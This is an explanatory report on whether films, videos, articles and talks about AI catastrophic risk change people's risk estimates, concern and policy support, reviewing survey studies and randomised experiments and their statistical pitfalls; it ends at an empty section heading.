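# Does persuasive media about AI risk change viewers' beliefs, and do prior beliefs predict who recommends it?

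## What is being tested when someone asks whether AI risk media works?

A growing number of films, online videos, articles and talks warn the public about AI catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Makers of films and videos have since tried to bring that message to people who will never read such a statement. Surveys and experiments can test whether they succeed, and the answer depends on the work, the audience and the change being measured.

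### The media

A cinema documentary presents AI risk at feature length and through a story. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute film released in March 2026, follows a father-to-be trying to find out what is happening with AI, according to its distributor (Focus Features, *The AI Doc*, 2026). The film combines warnings with other views of AI. The blogger Zvi, in *Movie Review*, describes interviews with researchers who fear extinction, then technology optimists, then critics of present harms such as deepfakes, then the chief executives of leading AI companies, followed by a call for viewers to contact Congress.

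Long online videos reach people through YouTube's recommendations and links from friends. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours made a 40-minute video about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. It told its readers in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that "it's time for the broader public to enter the conversation". The video had passed 10 million views by March 2026 (Messinger and Floyd, *New Video*, 2026).

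News clips and articles are much shorter. CNN's "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race" lasts a few minutes, and Vox's "The case that AI threatens humanity" is billed as a 500-word explanation. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know more about such dangers, tested both. Otto (2023) describes the work in *Paper Summary*.

At a public talk, the audience can challenge the speaker. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes. The host then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute moderated conversation, after which the audience asked questions. The host and Soares surveyed the audience themselves and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

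### Five outcomes

People who ask whether AI risk media "works" may mean any of five outcomes: viewers' estimated probability of catastrophe, concern, policy support, intention to recommend it and sharing behaviour. For example, a hypothetical viewer, Ruth, goes to see *The AI Doc*. Beforehand, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, rates her concern at 4 out of 10 and has no opinion on regulating AI. Her initial position is what she believes about the risk before the film, and her attitude shift is the difference between her answers before and after it.

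Ruth's estimated probability depends heavily on the question. Kestin and Soares asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges from under 5% to above 95%. The Observatory asked for the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction in the next century. Someone who expects governments to step in could honestly answer 40% to the first question and 10% to the second. Even if an interview in the film persuades Ruth to raise her estimate from 10% to 20%, she may be no more worried than before, because she has long seen AI as an abstract danger, like asteroids.

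Concern is how much AI risk troubles Ruth. In a follow-up study in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory measured concern separately from probability, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the news items ranked differently on the two measures. Ruth could leave the cinema still putting the probability at 10%, but with her concern up from 4 to 7 because the director was asking about his son's future and she has a son too.

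Policy support is agreement with a specific action, such as passing a law, signing a treaty or ordering a pause. The Observatory asked people how likely they were to vote for a moratorium on AI development. Kestin and Soares asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which calls the risk "a global priority". Agreeing with it falls somewhere between concern and policy support, since a person can agree and still oppose every proposed bill. Ruth might learn for the first time that people are proposing an international treaty and decide she is in favour, without any change in her probability estimate or level of concern.

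Recommendation intention is a stated willingness to recommend or share a work. In the closest model, a climate change study titled *An inconvenient source?*, Yeo, Binder and colleagues (2018) asked viewers on a seven-point scale how likely they were to "tell others about the information presented in the video", and asked separately about trying to persuade friends. This separation makes sense because someone can recommend a film without wanting to convert anyone. Ruth might not change her mind at all and still tell her colleagues to see the film because it was fair and held her attention. Something similar happened with the real film. Zvi records praise from Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of building AI faster, and a strong recommendation from Rob Bensinger of Soares's institute, which wants a treaty to stop AI development.

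Sharing behaviour is an observed act, such as forwarding a link, and it can differ from what viewers say they will do. Someone who ticks "very likely" on a questionnaire may forget to share the trailer, while someone who ticks "unlikely" may send it to a relative that night. Psychologists have long held that intentions predict acts best when the chance to act comes soon after the question, so Yeo and colleagues picked behaviours that were easy to perform straight after viewing. Video makers such as 80,000 Hours (2025) can count likes and measure the share of traffic from outside YouTube, which is a rough indicator of link sharing. These figures don't show what the sharers believed beforehand.

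### Two ways to study a message

In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people before and after a message, with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares used this method, as did the Existential Risk Observatory. It can establish whether answers changed, by how much, and among which members of the audience, but not whether the message caused the change, because other events between the two questionnaires may also have affected the answers. Those events may matter very little over an evening, but they can matter a lot over months. For example, the share of the Observatory's participants who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction before seeing any of its material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory suspected that the news coverage following ChatGPT's release caused the rise.

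A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning people by chance to a message or a comparison group. The groups differ at the outset only by luck, and both get the same news and the same questions. Suppose the average estimate rises from 20% to 28% among people who watch a film about AI, and from 20% to 23% among people who watch one about glaciers. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between those assigned the message and those assigned the comparison, which here is 28 minus 23, or 5 points. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would have put the effect at 8 points. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* cautions that the difference between groups is the effect plus some random noise, which matters in small studies.

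What the comparison group sees determines which effect a study can measure. Yeo and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of four versions of a clip from the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, all with the same narration. The study could therefore test whether Al Gore on screen made viewers more willing to talk about the climate than an anonymous narrator did, but not whether watching the clip made them more willing than watching no clip.

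Researchers can also combine the two methods and question both groups before and after, which removes much of the noise because they know where each person started. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an estimate that including the earlier questions cuts the number of people needed to detect a small effect from about 1,000 to between 200 and 600. An old worry about this design was that people would stick to an answer they had just given. In their own test with 13,163 respondents, Jordan and colleagues found that asking beforehand shrinks the measured effect slightly, but they think the design is usually still worth using.

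Researchers can randomly assign people to watch a film about AI risk, but they can't randomly assign people's prior beliefs. To study whether those beliefs predict who recommends the film, they have to compare people who already hold different beliefs, and who will also differ in age, politics and circle of friends.

### Reading the numbers

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. The rise from 6.9% to 12.3% is 5.4 percentage points, or growth of 78%, because 5.4 is 78% of 6.9. Published summaries have confused these measures. The Observatory's follow-up gives that growth as 178%, and Otto writes "6.8%" for a rise from 13.5% to 20.3%, which is 6.8 percentage points, or an increase of about half.

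By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were really no effect. Suppose two people change their estimates after a talk and both go up. If up and down were equally likely, this would happen a quarter of the time (½ × ½), so p = 0.25, which is weak evidence of an effect. If nine people change their estimates and all nine go up, p is (½)⁹, or about 0.002. A significant result isn't necessarily important, since a shift of one percentage point will be significant in a large enough sample. Significance also doesn't establish cause, since a before-and-after study can show a highly significant shift that the message did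 not produce.

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two things go together across a group of people. It runs from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no such pattern, to 1, where they rise in step. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for. If initial position and recommendation intention had a correlation of 0.3, initial position would account for 9% of the variation in recommendation intention.

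### Three ways a screening can mislead

Suppose 60 of a town's 1,000 adults attend a free screening of a film about AI risk, and the film changes nobody's mind. All 60 have a settled view that the chance of catastrophe is about 40%, but people are vague about such numbers, so on any given day a third of them say 30%, a third say 40% and a third say 50%.

The 20 people who began lowest, at 30%, again scatter around 40% on the second questionnaire, so their average has risen by 10 percentage points. The 20 who began at 50% have fallen by 10 points, and the average of all 60 has not moved. This is regression to the mean, in which people picked for an extreme first answer tend to give a less extreme second one. The organisers could mistake the low scorers' rise for the film persuading doubters. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, found the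 same effect in 118 people who had received no treatment. Three months later, the average of those with the worst physical health scores had risen by 8 points on a 100-point scale, while the others' average had not changed. A comparison group solves the problem because its low scorers rise just as far. Without one, a finding that sceptics moved the most may only reflect regression to the mean.

Now suppose that 12 of the 60 guess what the organisers are hoping for and add 10 points to their second answer. The average rises by 2 points although no belief has changed. This is a demand effect, a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. Some questions invite it more than others. Noah Wilson's pilot study asked participants whether the material had made them more concerned, which makes the hoped-for answer fairly obvious. Researchers disagree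 about how much demand effects matter in general. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that their likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, tested for them with more than 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are robust to them. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) offers a less comforting explanation: people who barely read the questions cannot guess the hypothesis. If that is right, the reassuring results apply less well to a lecture hall, where the audience is attentive and the speaker is present.

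The last trap is self-selection, the tendency of people who choose to watch or respond to differ from those who do not. If the 940 adults who stayed at home put the risk at 15% on average, the town's true average is 16.5%, compared with 40% in the room. If the film had really raised its audience's average estimate by 5 percentage points, the town's average would have risen by 0.3 points. Selection also happens within an audience. About 180 people attended the Harvard talk, and Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after answers for 89 of them.

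### What researchers have tested so far

Most studies of AI risk messages so far have used short messages and paid participants, not feature films and the audiences who choose them. The Observatory showed each of its clips and articles to 50 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Wilson's participants spent about three minutes on his material. Even in the climate documentary experiment, students watched only 3 minutes and 26 seconds of the film. Paid participants watch whatever the survey shows them, including things they would never have chosen, and then answer questions immediately and alone. People who buy a ticket for *The AI Doc* usually know what it is about, hear from optimists as well as people who are worried, and may discuss it afterward. A full-length film could plausibly persuade people more than a clip because it has time to make them care, or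 less because it also presents the case against worrying.

The Harvard survey is a rare study of a real, unpaid audience, though the audience was at a talk and the survey had no comparison group. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory called for research on documentaries and for data on what people do as well as what they report. 80,000 Hours, whose videos had millions of views, wrote at the end of 2025 that it still had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour.

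## Do people rate the risk higher after watching or listening?

People tend to give a higher estimate of AI catastrophic risk right after a warning about it. In the two studies that asked for an estimate before and after, the average rose by about 7 percentage points among people who saw a short video or article, and by about 6 among people who went to a talk. A third study asked people whether a short text had affected them, and about four in five said they were more concerned.

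### Short videos and articles

Alexia Georgiadis ran the earliest of these studies for the Existential Risk Observatory in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Otto published a summary the following March. She recruited 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands through Prolific, 50 for each of ten news items. Each person completed both questionnaires in a single online form. Three items were videos: one of Elon Musk giving warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking. The other seven were articles, four from American outlets and three from Dutch newspapers.

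Georgiadis questioned 500 people before and after they watched or listened to an item, and used two indicators of whether they had become more aware of the risk. For "Human Extinction Events", participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. She counted them as more aware if they added AI to their second ranking or moved it higher. Between 26% and 64% of participants did so, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. For "Human Extinction Percentage", participants estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction in the same period, and she counted them as more aware if their estimate rose. The mean estimate across all participants rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

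Georgiadis coded a fall in a viewer's estimate as "no effect", the same as no change, so the percentages can show an effect where there is none. Suppose 50 people watch a clip about gardening, and few of them remember exactly what number they gave five minutes earlier. Twelve give a higher number, twelve give a lower one and 26 repeat the same one. The average hasn't moved, but this coding would count the clip as raising awareness of AI risk in 24% of viewers. A reader, Vasco Grilo, raised the problem in the comments on Otto's summary, and Otto replied that the full paper also compares average estimates. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is a comparison of that kind, and it is more reliable because it takes falls into account.

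The ranking is less exposed to this problem because only about 7% of the first round's American participants named AI before seeing anything, and only they could later drop it or move it down. But someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will have AI in mind when asked to name causes of extinction a minute later, so they may name it even if they don't think it is any more likely than before.

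Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did. If that is a simple difference between two averages, the articles raised it by about 5.4 points and the videos by about 10.2. But three videos are very few to generalise from, and the videos and articles differed in more than format. All the videos were in English, while three of the articles were in Dutch. One of the Dutch articles argued that politicians in The Hague needed a more ambitious digital agenda, a much milder message than PewDiePie's announcement that we are all going to die.

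The CNN clip did especially well, and readers of the summary disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius explained it. Jakub Kraus replied that CNBC's article was also mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable results. He added that most of the CNN clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whom he thought an excellent speaker. Either could be right, because the items differed in speaker, script, length and outlet, and only 50 people saw each one.

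Women's estimates rose by 4.3 points more than men's, and estimates from people with a bachelor's degree rose by 3 points more than those from people with other levels of education. Peter Wildeford, another commenter, warned that Prolific's participants are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If graduates respond more and are overrepresented on Prolific, the same items would probably have raised the general public's estimates a little less.

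The Observatory's follow-up in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven new items, also measured concern.

| Item | Rise in mean estimate (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | about 8 | 1.5 |
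| Fox News video, on the White House's response | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI "godfather's" warning | about 4 | 0.9 |

Both averages rose for every item, but the order of the items is not very reliable. For example, on the ranking of extinction events, *The Economist* came first with 52% of participants more aware, and three items followed with 48%, a difference of two people in groups of 50. The means also don't show how unevenly people's ratings changed. The median rose less for CNN, both Fox items and the Barten and Yampolskiy article than for the others, and the Existential Risk Observatory suspects that a few people with very large increases pulled up the CNN and Fox averages.

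The Observatory attributes the differences to trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox surveys. This is plausible for concern, where both Fox items came last, but it doesn't explain why the Fox video did as well as *The Economist* on the estimates. The items also made different arguments, so a researcher would need to show people the same words under two different logos to isolate the effect of trust.

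Audiences have become much more aware of AI risk since the 2022 study. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction reached 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. The Observatory calls this a rough measure and says some participants clearly don't take every question seriously. Still, a repeat of the 2022 study would have fewer people to introduce to the idea.

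### A talk and a conversation

At the Harvard event, Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The host, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, had gathered objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that large language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand human values because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares received 129 anonymous responses before the event and 113 after it, and they could match the before and after responses of 89 people.

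The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but hardly anyone moved by 6 points. Fifty-four people gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. Because people chose from ranges, moving up from one of the middle ranges to the next counted as a rise of 20 points. Changes within a range weren't recorded, so someone whose private estimate went from 42% to 58% would have ticked "40–60%" both times.

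The median rose from 50% to 70%, a much larger change than in the mean. The median here is the answer of the 45th of 89 people, ranked by their estimates. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could take only seven values, and the next one above 50% was 70%. If 44 people answer 60% or more, the 45th person is in the 40–60% range and the median is 50%, but if one more person answers 60% or more, the median becomes 70%. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher gives a better sense of scale, and it rose from 57% to 65%.

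The shift is too lopsided to be chance. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split of 29 to 6 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Kestin and Soares also give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning that the split is 3,734 times as likely if each of these people had an 83% chance of going up as it is if each had a 50% chance. Any assumed chance other than 83% would give a lower ratio, because 83% is the share who did go up.

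People new to the subject changed their risk ratings much more than people who knew it. The table groups the results by how much people had already heard or read about the arguments for AI catastrophic risk.

| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
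| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person, who had heard nothing, also raised their estimate. The correlation between familiarity and shift was −0.38, between medium and large on Cohen's scale. A simple explanation is that an argument has most effect the first time someone hears it. Experts have usually heard the arguments already, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise found only minor changes of opinion among 111 AI experts after a short reading. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts at Harvard may also have been better able to appreciate the objections Kestin raised, but only two people lowered their estimates, which is weak evidence for this.

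Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might have concluded that she had known very little beforehand, while someone unmoved might have decided that he had heard it all before. Some of the pattern could therefore arise because the shift affected reported familiarity, rather than the other way round. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this problem.

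Kestin and Soares report that people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe before the event did not significantly predict who shifted. Newcomers to the subject also did not start with higher or lower estimates than people already familiar with it.

The survey didn't ask whether people recommended the talk or the book to anyone, so this finding covers only shifts in their ratings. It is also weaker than it may sound. Kestin and Soares give no figure for the relationship, and with 89 people a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.21 to count as significant, so they could easily have missed a small one. The scale also couldn't record increases from people who began above 95% or decreases from people who began under 5%.

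Confidence rose along with the estimates. On a five-point scale, the mean went from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. This suggests that the talk left people feeling clearer about the subject, but a person who wanted to please the speaker might also have ticked a higher number on both questions.

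Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people, but it had almost no room to grow. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

This audience's starting estimate was unusually high. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 16.2%, about a third as high, on a similar question that did not assume companies proceed unimpeded. The audience members who answered both before and after may have been even less typical, because another 40 answered only before, and some of those may have left early because they were unimpressed. If all 40 had stayed and repeated their first answers, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

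Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, and he has spent years trying to persuade people of this conclusion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, which anonymous answers reduce but can't remove. They published their wording and results in enough detail for others to check, and the counts in the table add up.

### Asking people how much they changed

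Participants in the third study answered questions only after reading. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues for a mass movement to slow AI development and reports a pilot test of four short texts. One described experts' worries. Another explained how an AI that takes its goals literally might seek resources and resist being switched off. In the third, an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company must hire an adult to run it, and can't tell the honest candidates from the schemers. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Wilson randomly assigned each of 100 Americans one text, then asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their views on federal regulation of the AI industry.

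In all, 79% said they were more concerned, 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Wilson reports that 80% were more supportive of regulation in one place and 81% in another. The 80% figure matches both his breakdown (21% slightly more supportive, 27% moderately and 32% much more) and the average of the results for the four texts.

The group sizes don't match his description either. Wilson says that each text's results come from 20 people, but every percentage he gives for them is a multiple of 4. One person is 5% of a group of 20 and 4% of a group of 25, so the groups must have had 25 members. He probably combined 20 people from Prolific with the five friends or relatives who had tried out each survey. He thanks his friends and family for putting up with him "talking their ears off about AI risks for months", so they knew what he was hoping to find. Their answers alone can't explain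 the result, because even if all 20 friends and relatives said they were more concerned, 59 of the 80 people from Prolific (74%) must have said so too.

The answer options are a bigger problem. Participants could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so someone answering at random would have a 60% chance of picking a "more concerned" option.

Answers to even a well-balanced version of the question would be hard to trust, because people are bad at reporting how their attitudes have changed. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people who are asked how their attitude changed often seem to report what their attitude is. A woman who has wanted strict AI laws for years might read Wilson's text and tick "much more supportive" because that is the closest option to "strongly in favour". In their experiments, Graham and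 Coppock let some participants state their opinion first, which greatly reduced exaggerated reports of change. They recommend asking people what they would have thought without the information. Wilson did neither, so some of his 80% probably supported regulation all along.

This might also explain why more people said they were much more supportive of regulation (32%) than said they were much more concerned (21%), although the texts were mainly about danger. Of the 25 people who read the story of gradual loss of control, 24 were more in favour of regulation, the most for any of the four texts. That story includes a character who calls for regulating every AI company. But the differences between the texts were not statistically significant for concern (p = 0.18) or for support for regulation (p = 0.40).

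Wilson also reads too much into a Cohen's f of 0.228 for concern, which he takes to show that the texts had a moderate impact. Cohen's f compares the spread between the groups' averages with the spread within the groups, so here it measures how much average concern differed between readers of the four texts. If all four texts had alarmed their readers equally, f would have been close to zero, even if the readers were very alarmed. Measuring the effect of reading would have required a group that read something else.

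### Other explanations for the rise

Even without such a group, the design of these studies makes some explanations unlikely. The news can hardly have changed people's minds in the hour or less between the two questionnaires, and regression to the mean doesn't move the average of a whole group.

Demand effects are harder to dismiss. The subject of these surveys must have been fairly clear to everyone who took them, and all three came from people or organisations that want the public to worry more. The Harvard results are weak evidence that politeness doesn't explain the whole rise, since the experts attended the same event and none of them raised their ratings, but they may simply have had firmer opinions. Georgiadis's participants had no speaker to please, and their average rose by about as much. Randomised experiments could show how much of either rise would remain after comparison with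 a control group.

Answering the same question twice might also push people's ratings up, perhaps because they take the risk more seriously the longer they think about it. One public debate showed no such rise. In June 2023, a Toronto audience voted before and after hearing two AI researchers defend the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and two others attack it. Support for the claim fell by 3 points, according to the Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). A swing that small could easily be noise, and a different mix of people may have voted the second time, because that vote took place by email after the voting system apparently failed. Unlike the Harvard audience, this one had also heard opponents of the claim argue their own case at equal length.

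## Does the change hold up against a comparison group?

The change partly holds up. In two large randomised experiments, people who read warnings about AI catastrophe rated AI's capability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who read no warning. The evidence that warnings make a catastrophe seem more likely is much weaker.

All of these results come from text, and researchers do not appear to have published a randomised experiment on a film or video about AI catastrophic risk. The closest match is a trial about jobs, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in which Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos. The first explains how technology can replace workers, and the second how it can make them more productive. The comparison group watches a video about the Coase theorem, an economics idea unrelated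 to AI. Half of the participants, whichever video they saw, then get questions that open with "Thinking about the advances in AI tools", which could show how much a reminder of AI alone changes people's answers. The registry lists no results. A trial of *The AI Doc* could copy this design by showing the comparison group a documentary on another subject.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, none of whom took part twice. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

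Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines about AI catastrophe, each with a short opening text. A second group read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read headlines about AI's benefits, and the comparison group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or politics.

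In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure they call capability. That wording combines two questions. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't could honestly give a high or low rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this, and in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

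The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines, compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Treatment effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
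| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines changed nothing, so with the adjustment each test needs stronger evidence to count as significant.

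The effect on beliefs about AI's capability to cause catastrophe is convincing on the five-point scale, where it appeared in two different groups of people, four months apart. It is less convincing on the ten-point scale. A rise of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 6% of the range, while a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10 is only 3%. If the headlines had changed a firm belief, the effects on the two scales should have been more similar.

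The article does not report an effect on the perceived likelihood of catastrophe, the closest match to the percentage estimates in the before-and-after studies. The headlines may therefore have convinced people that AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity without convincing them that it is likely to.

Demand effects could also account for some of the difference. A comparison group rules them out only if both groups are equally likely to guess what the researchers hope to find. People who have just read five headlines about AI ending humanity are more likely to guess this than people who have read nothing. Giving the comparison group headlines about asteroids or pandemics would have avoided this problem.

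### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. If reading about catastrophe has this effect, people who have just done so should rate present harms lower than the comparison group does.

Concern about immediate harms mostly didn't fall. Six of the seven effects on immediate harms in the table are positive, including the only statistically significant one. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed significance. That fall would have supported the critics if it had held up, but perceived impact rose slightly in the June experiment, which had more people. The headlines that made people take catastrophe more seriously may also have made them a little warier of AI in general.

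This doesn't test whether institutions get distracted. Survey participants can rate every problem 10 out of 10, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

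Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people worry much more about present harms than about catastrophe, and Gilardi repeats this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants did rate present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, even after reading about catastrophe. But worry depends on more than likelihood, which is why people who think a house fire is unlikely still buy insurance. Participants also rated the impact of catastrophic and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Some may have imagined something much milder, or taken the question to mean how much the topic matters.

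### An argument about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked for a probability, so their survey is closer in form to the before-and-after studies. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published it as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Grace and Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main one, and call the result "small and scrappy".

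Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% gave a higher answer the second time and 15% gave a lower one. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the roughly 175 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This is suggestive evidence that the arguments persuaded people, but it isn't statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The split was more uneven at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, where 33% went up and 7% went down.

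One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI "might threaten humanity", but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked ninth at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

AI Impacts treats this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. More charitably, participants may have found it a good argument that AI will change music, which it is, since nobody asked them whether it was a compelling reason to fear extinction. The ranking also exaggerates the differences between the arguments, since all eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5 and only about 45 people read each one.

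The music argument matters more for the 1.3-point rise, which is the average change among people who read real arguments, without subtracting any change among those who read about music. It is still a before-and-after result, even though the survey had a control. If the music readers' estimates rose by 1 point, the real arguments would have added only 0.3. Some individual answers are also hard to interpret as changes of belief. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

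### Counterarguments, sliders and experts

The first round of the AI Impacts survey had the opposite result. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Each argument in that round had counterarguments listed underneath. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by luck about 1% of the time. But Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people within a round to see counterarguments, so something else about the first round may have caused the difference. If counterarguments are this powerful, they could matter a lot for *The AI Doc*, which also features optimists.

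The Harvard audience also heard objections, and its estimates still rose, possibly because Soares could answer each objection, whereas the counterarguments in the survey went unanswered. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding a response after each counterargument, which would test this explanation.

The way people entered their estimates also made a big difference. They either typed a number, moved a slider, or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace thinks this is because it's hard to hit the same number twice on a slider if you don't remember it. Many of these changes were probably accidental.

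People who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The Harvard survey also used ranges, but its lowest was "under 5%", so some of the gap between its results and other surveys' may come from the choice of buttons. Researchers also have to turn each range into a single number before averaging them. Grace and Young used something like the geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into about 11%. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint, which would turn it into 15%.

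The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst at raising estimates. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Another reader pointed out that this might backfire because most participants already thought extinction or disempowerment was more likely than 5%. Their average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. Someone who starts at 20% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate.

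If this explanation is right, the same sentence could alarm someone who began at 1% and reassure someone who began at 20%, and the average would hide both changes. Researchers could check by showing some participants a quote from an expert who says 5% and others a quote from an expert who says 50%. The result would also show how much people's starting positions affect which way their attitudes shift.

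### Does more detail help?

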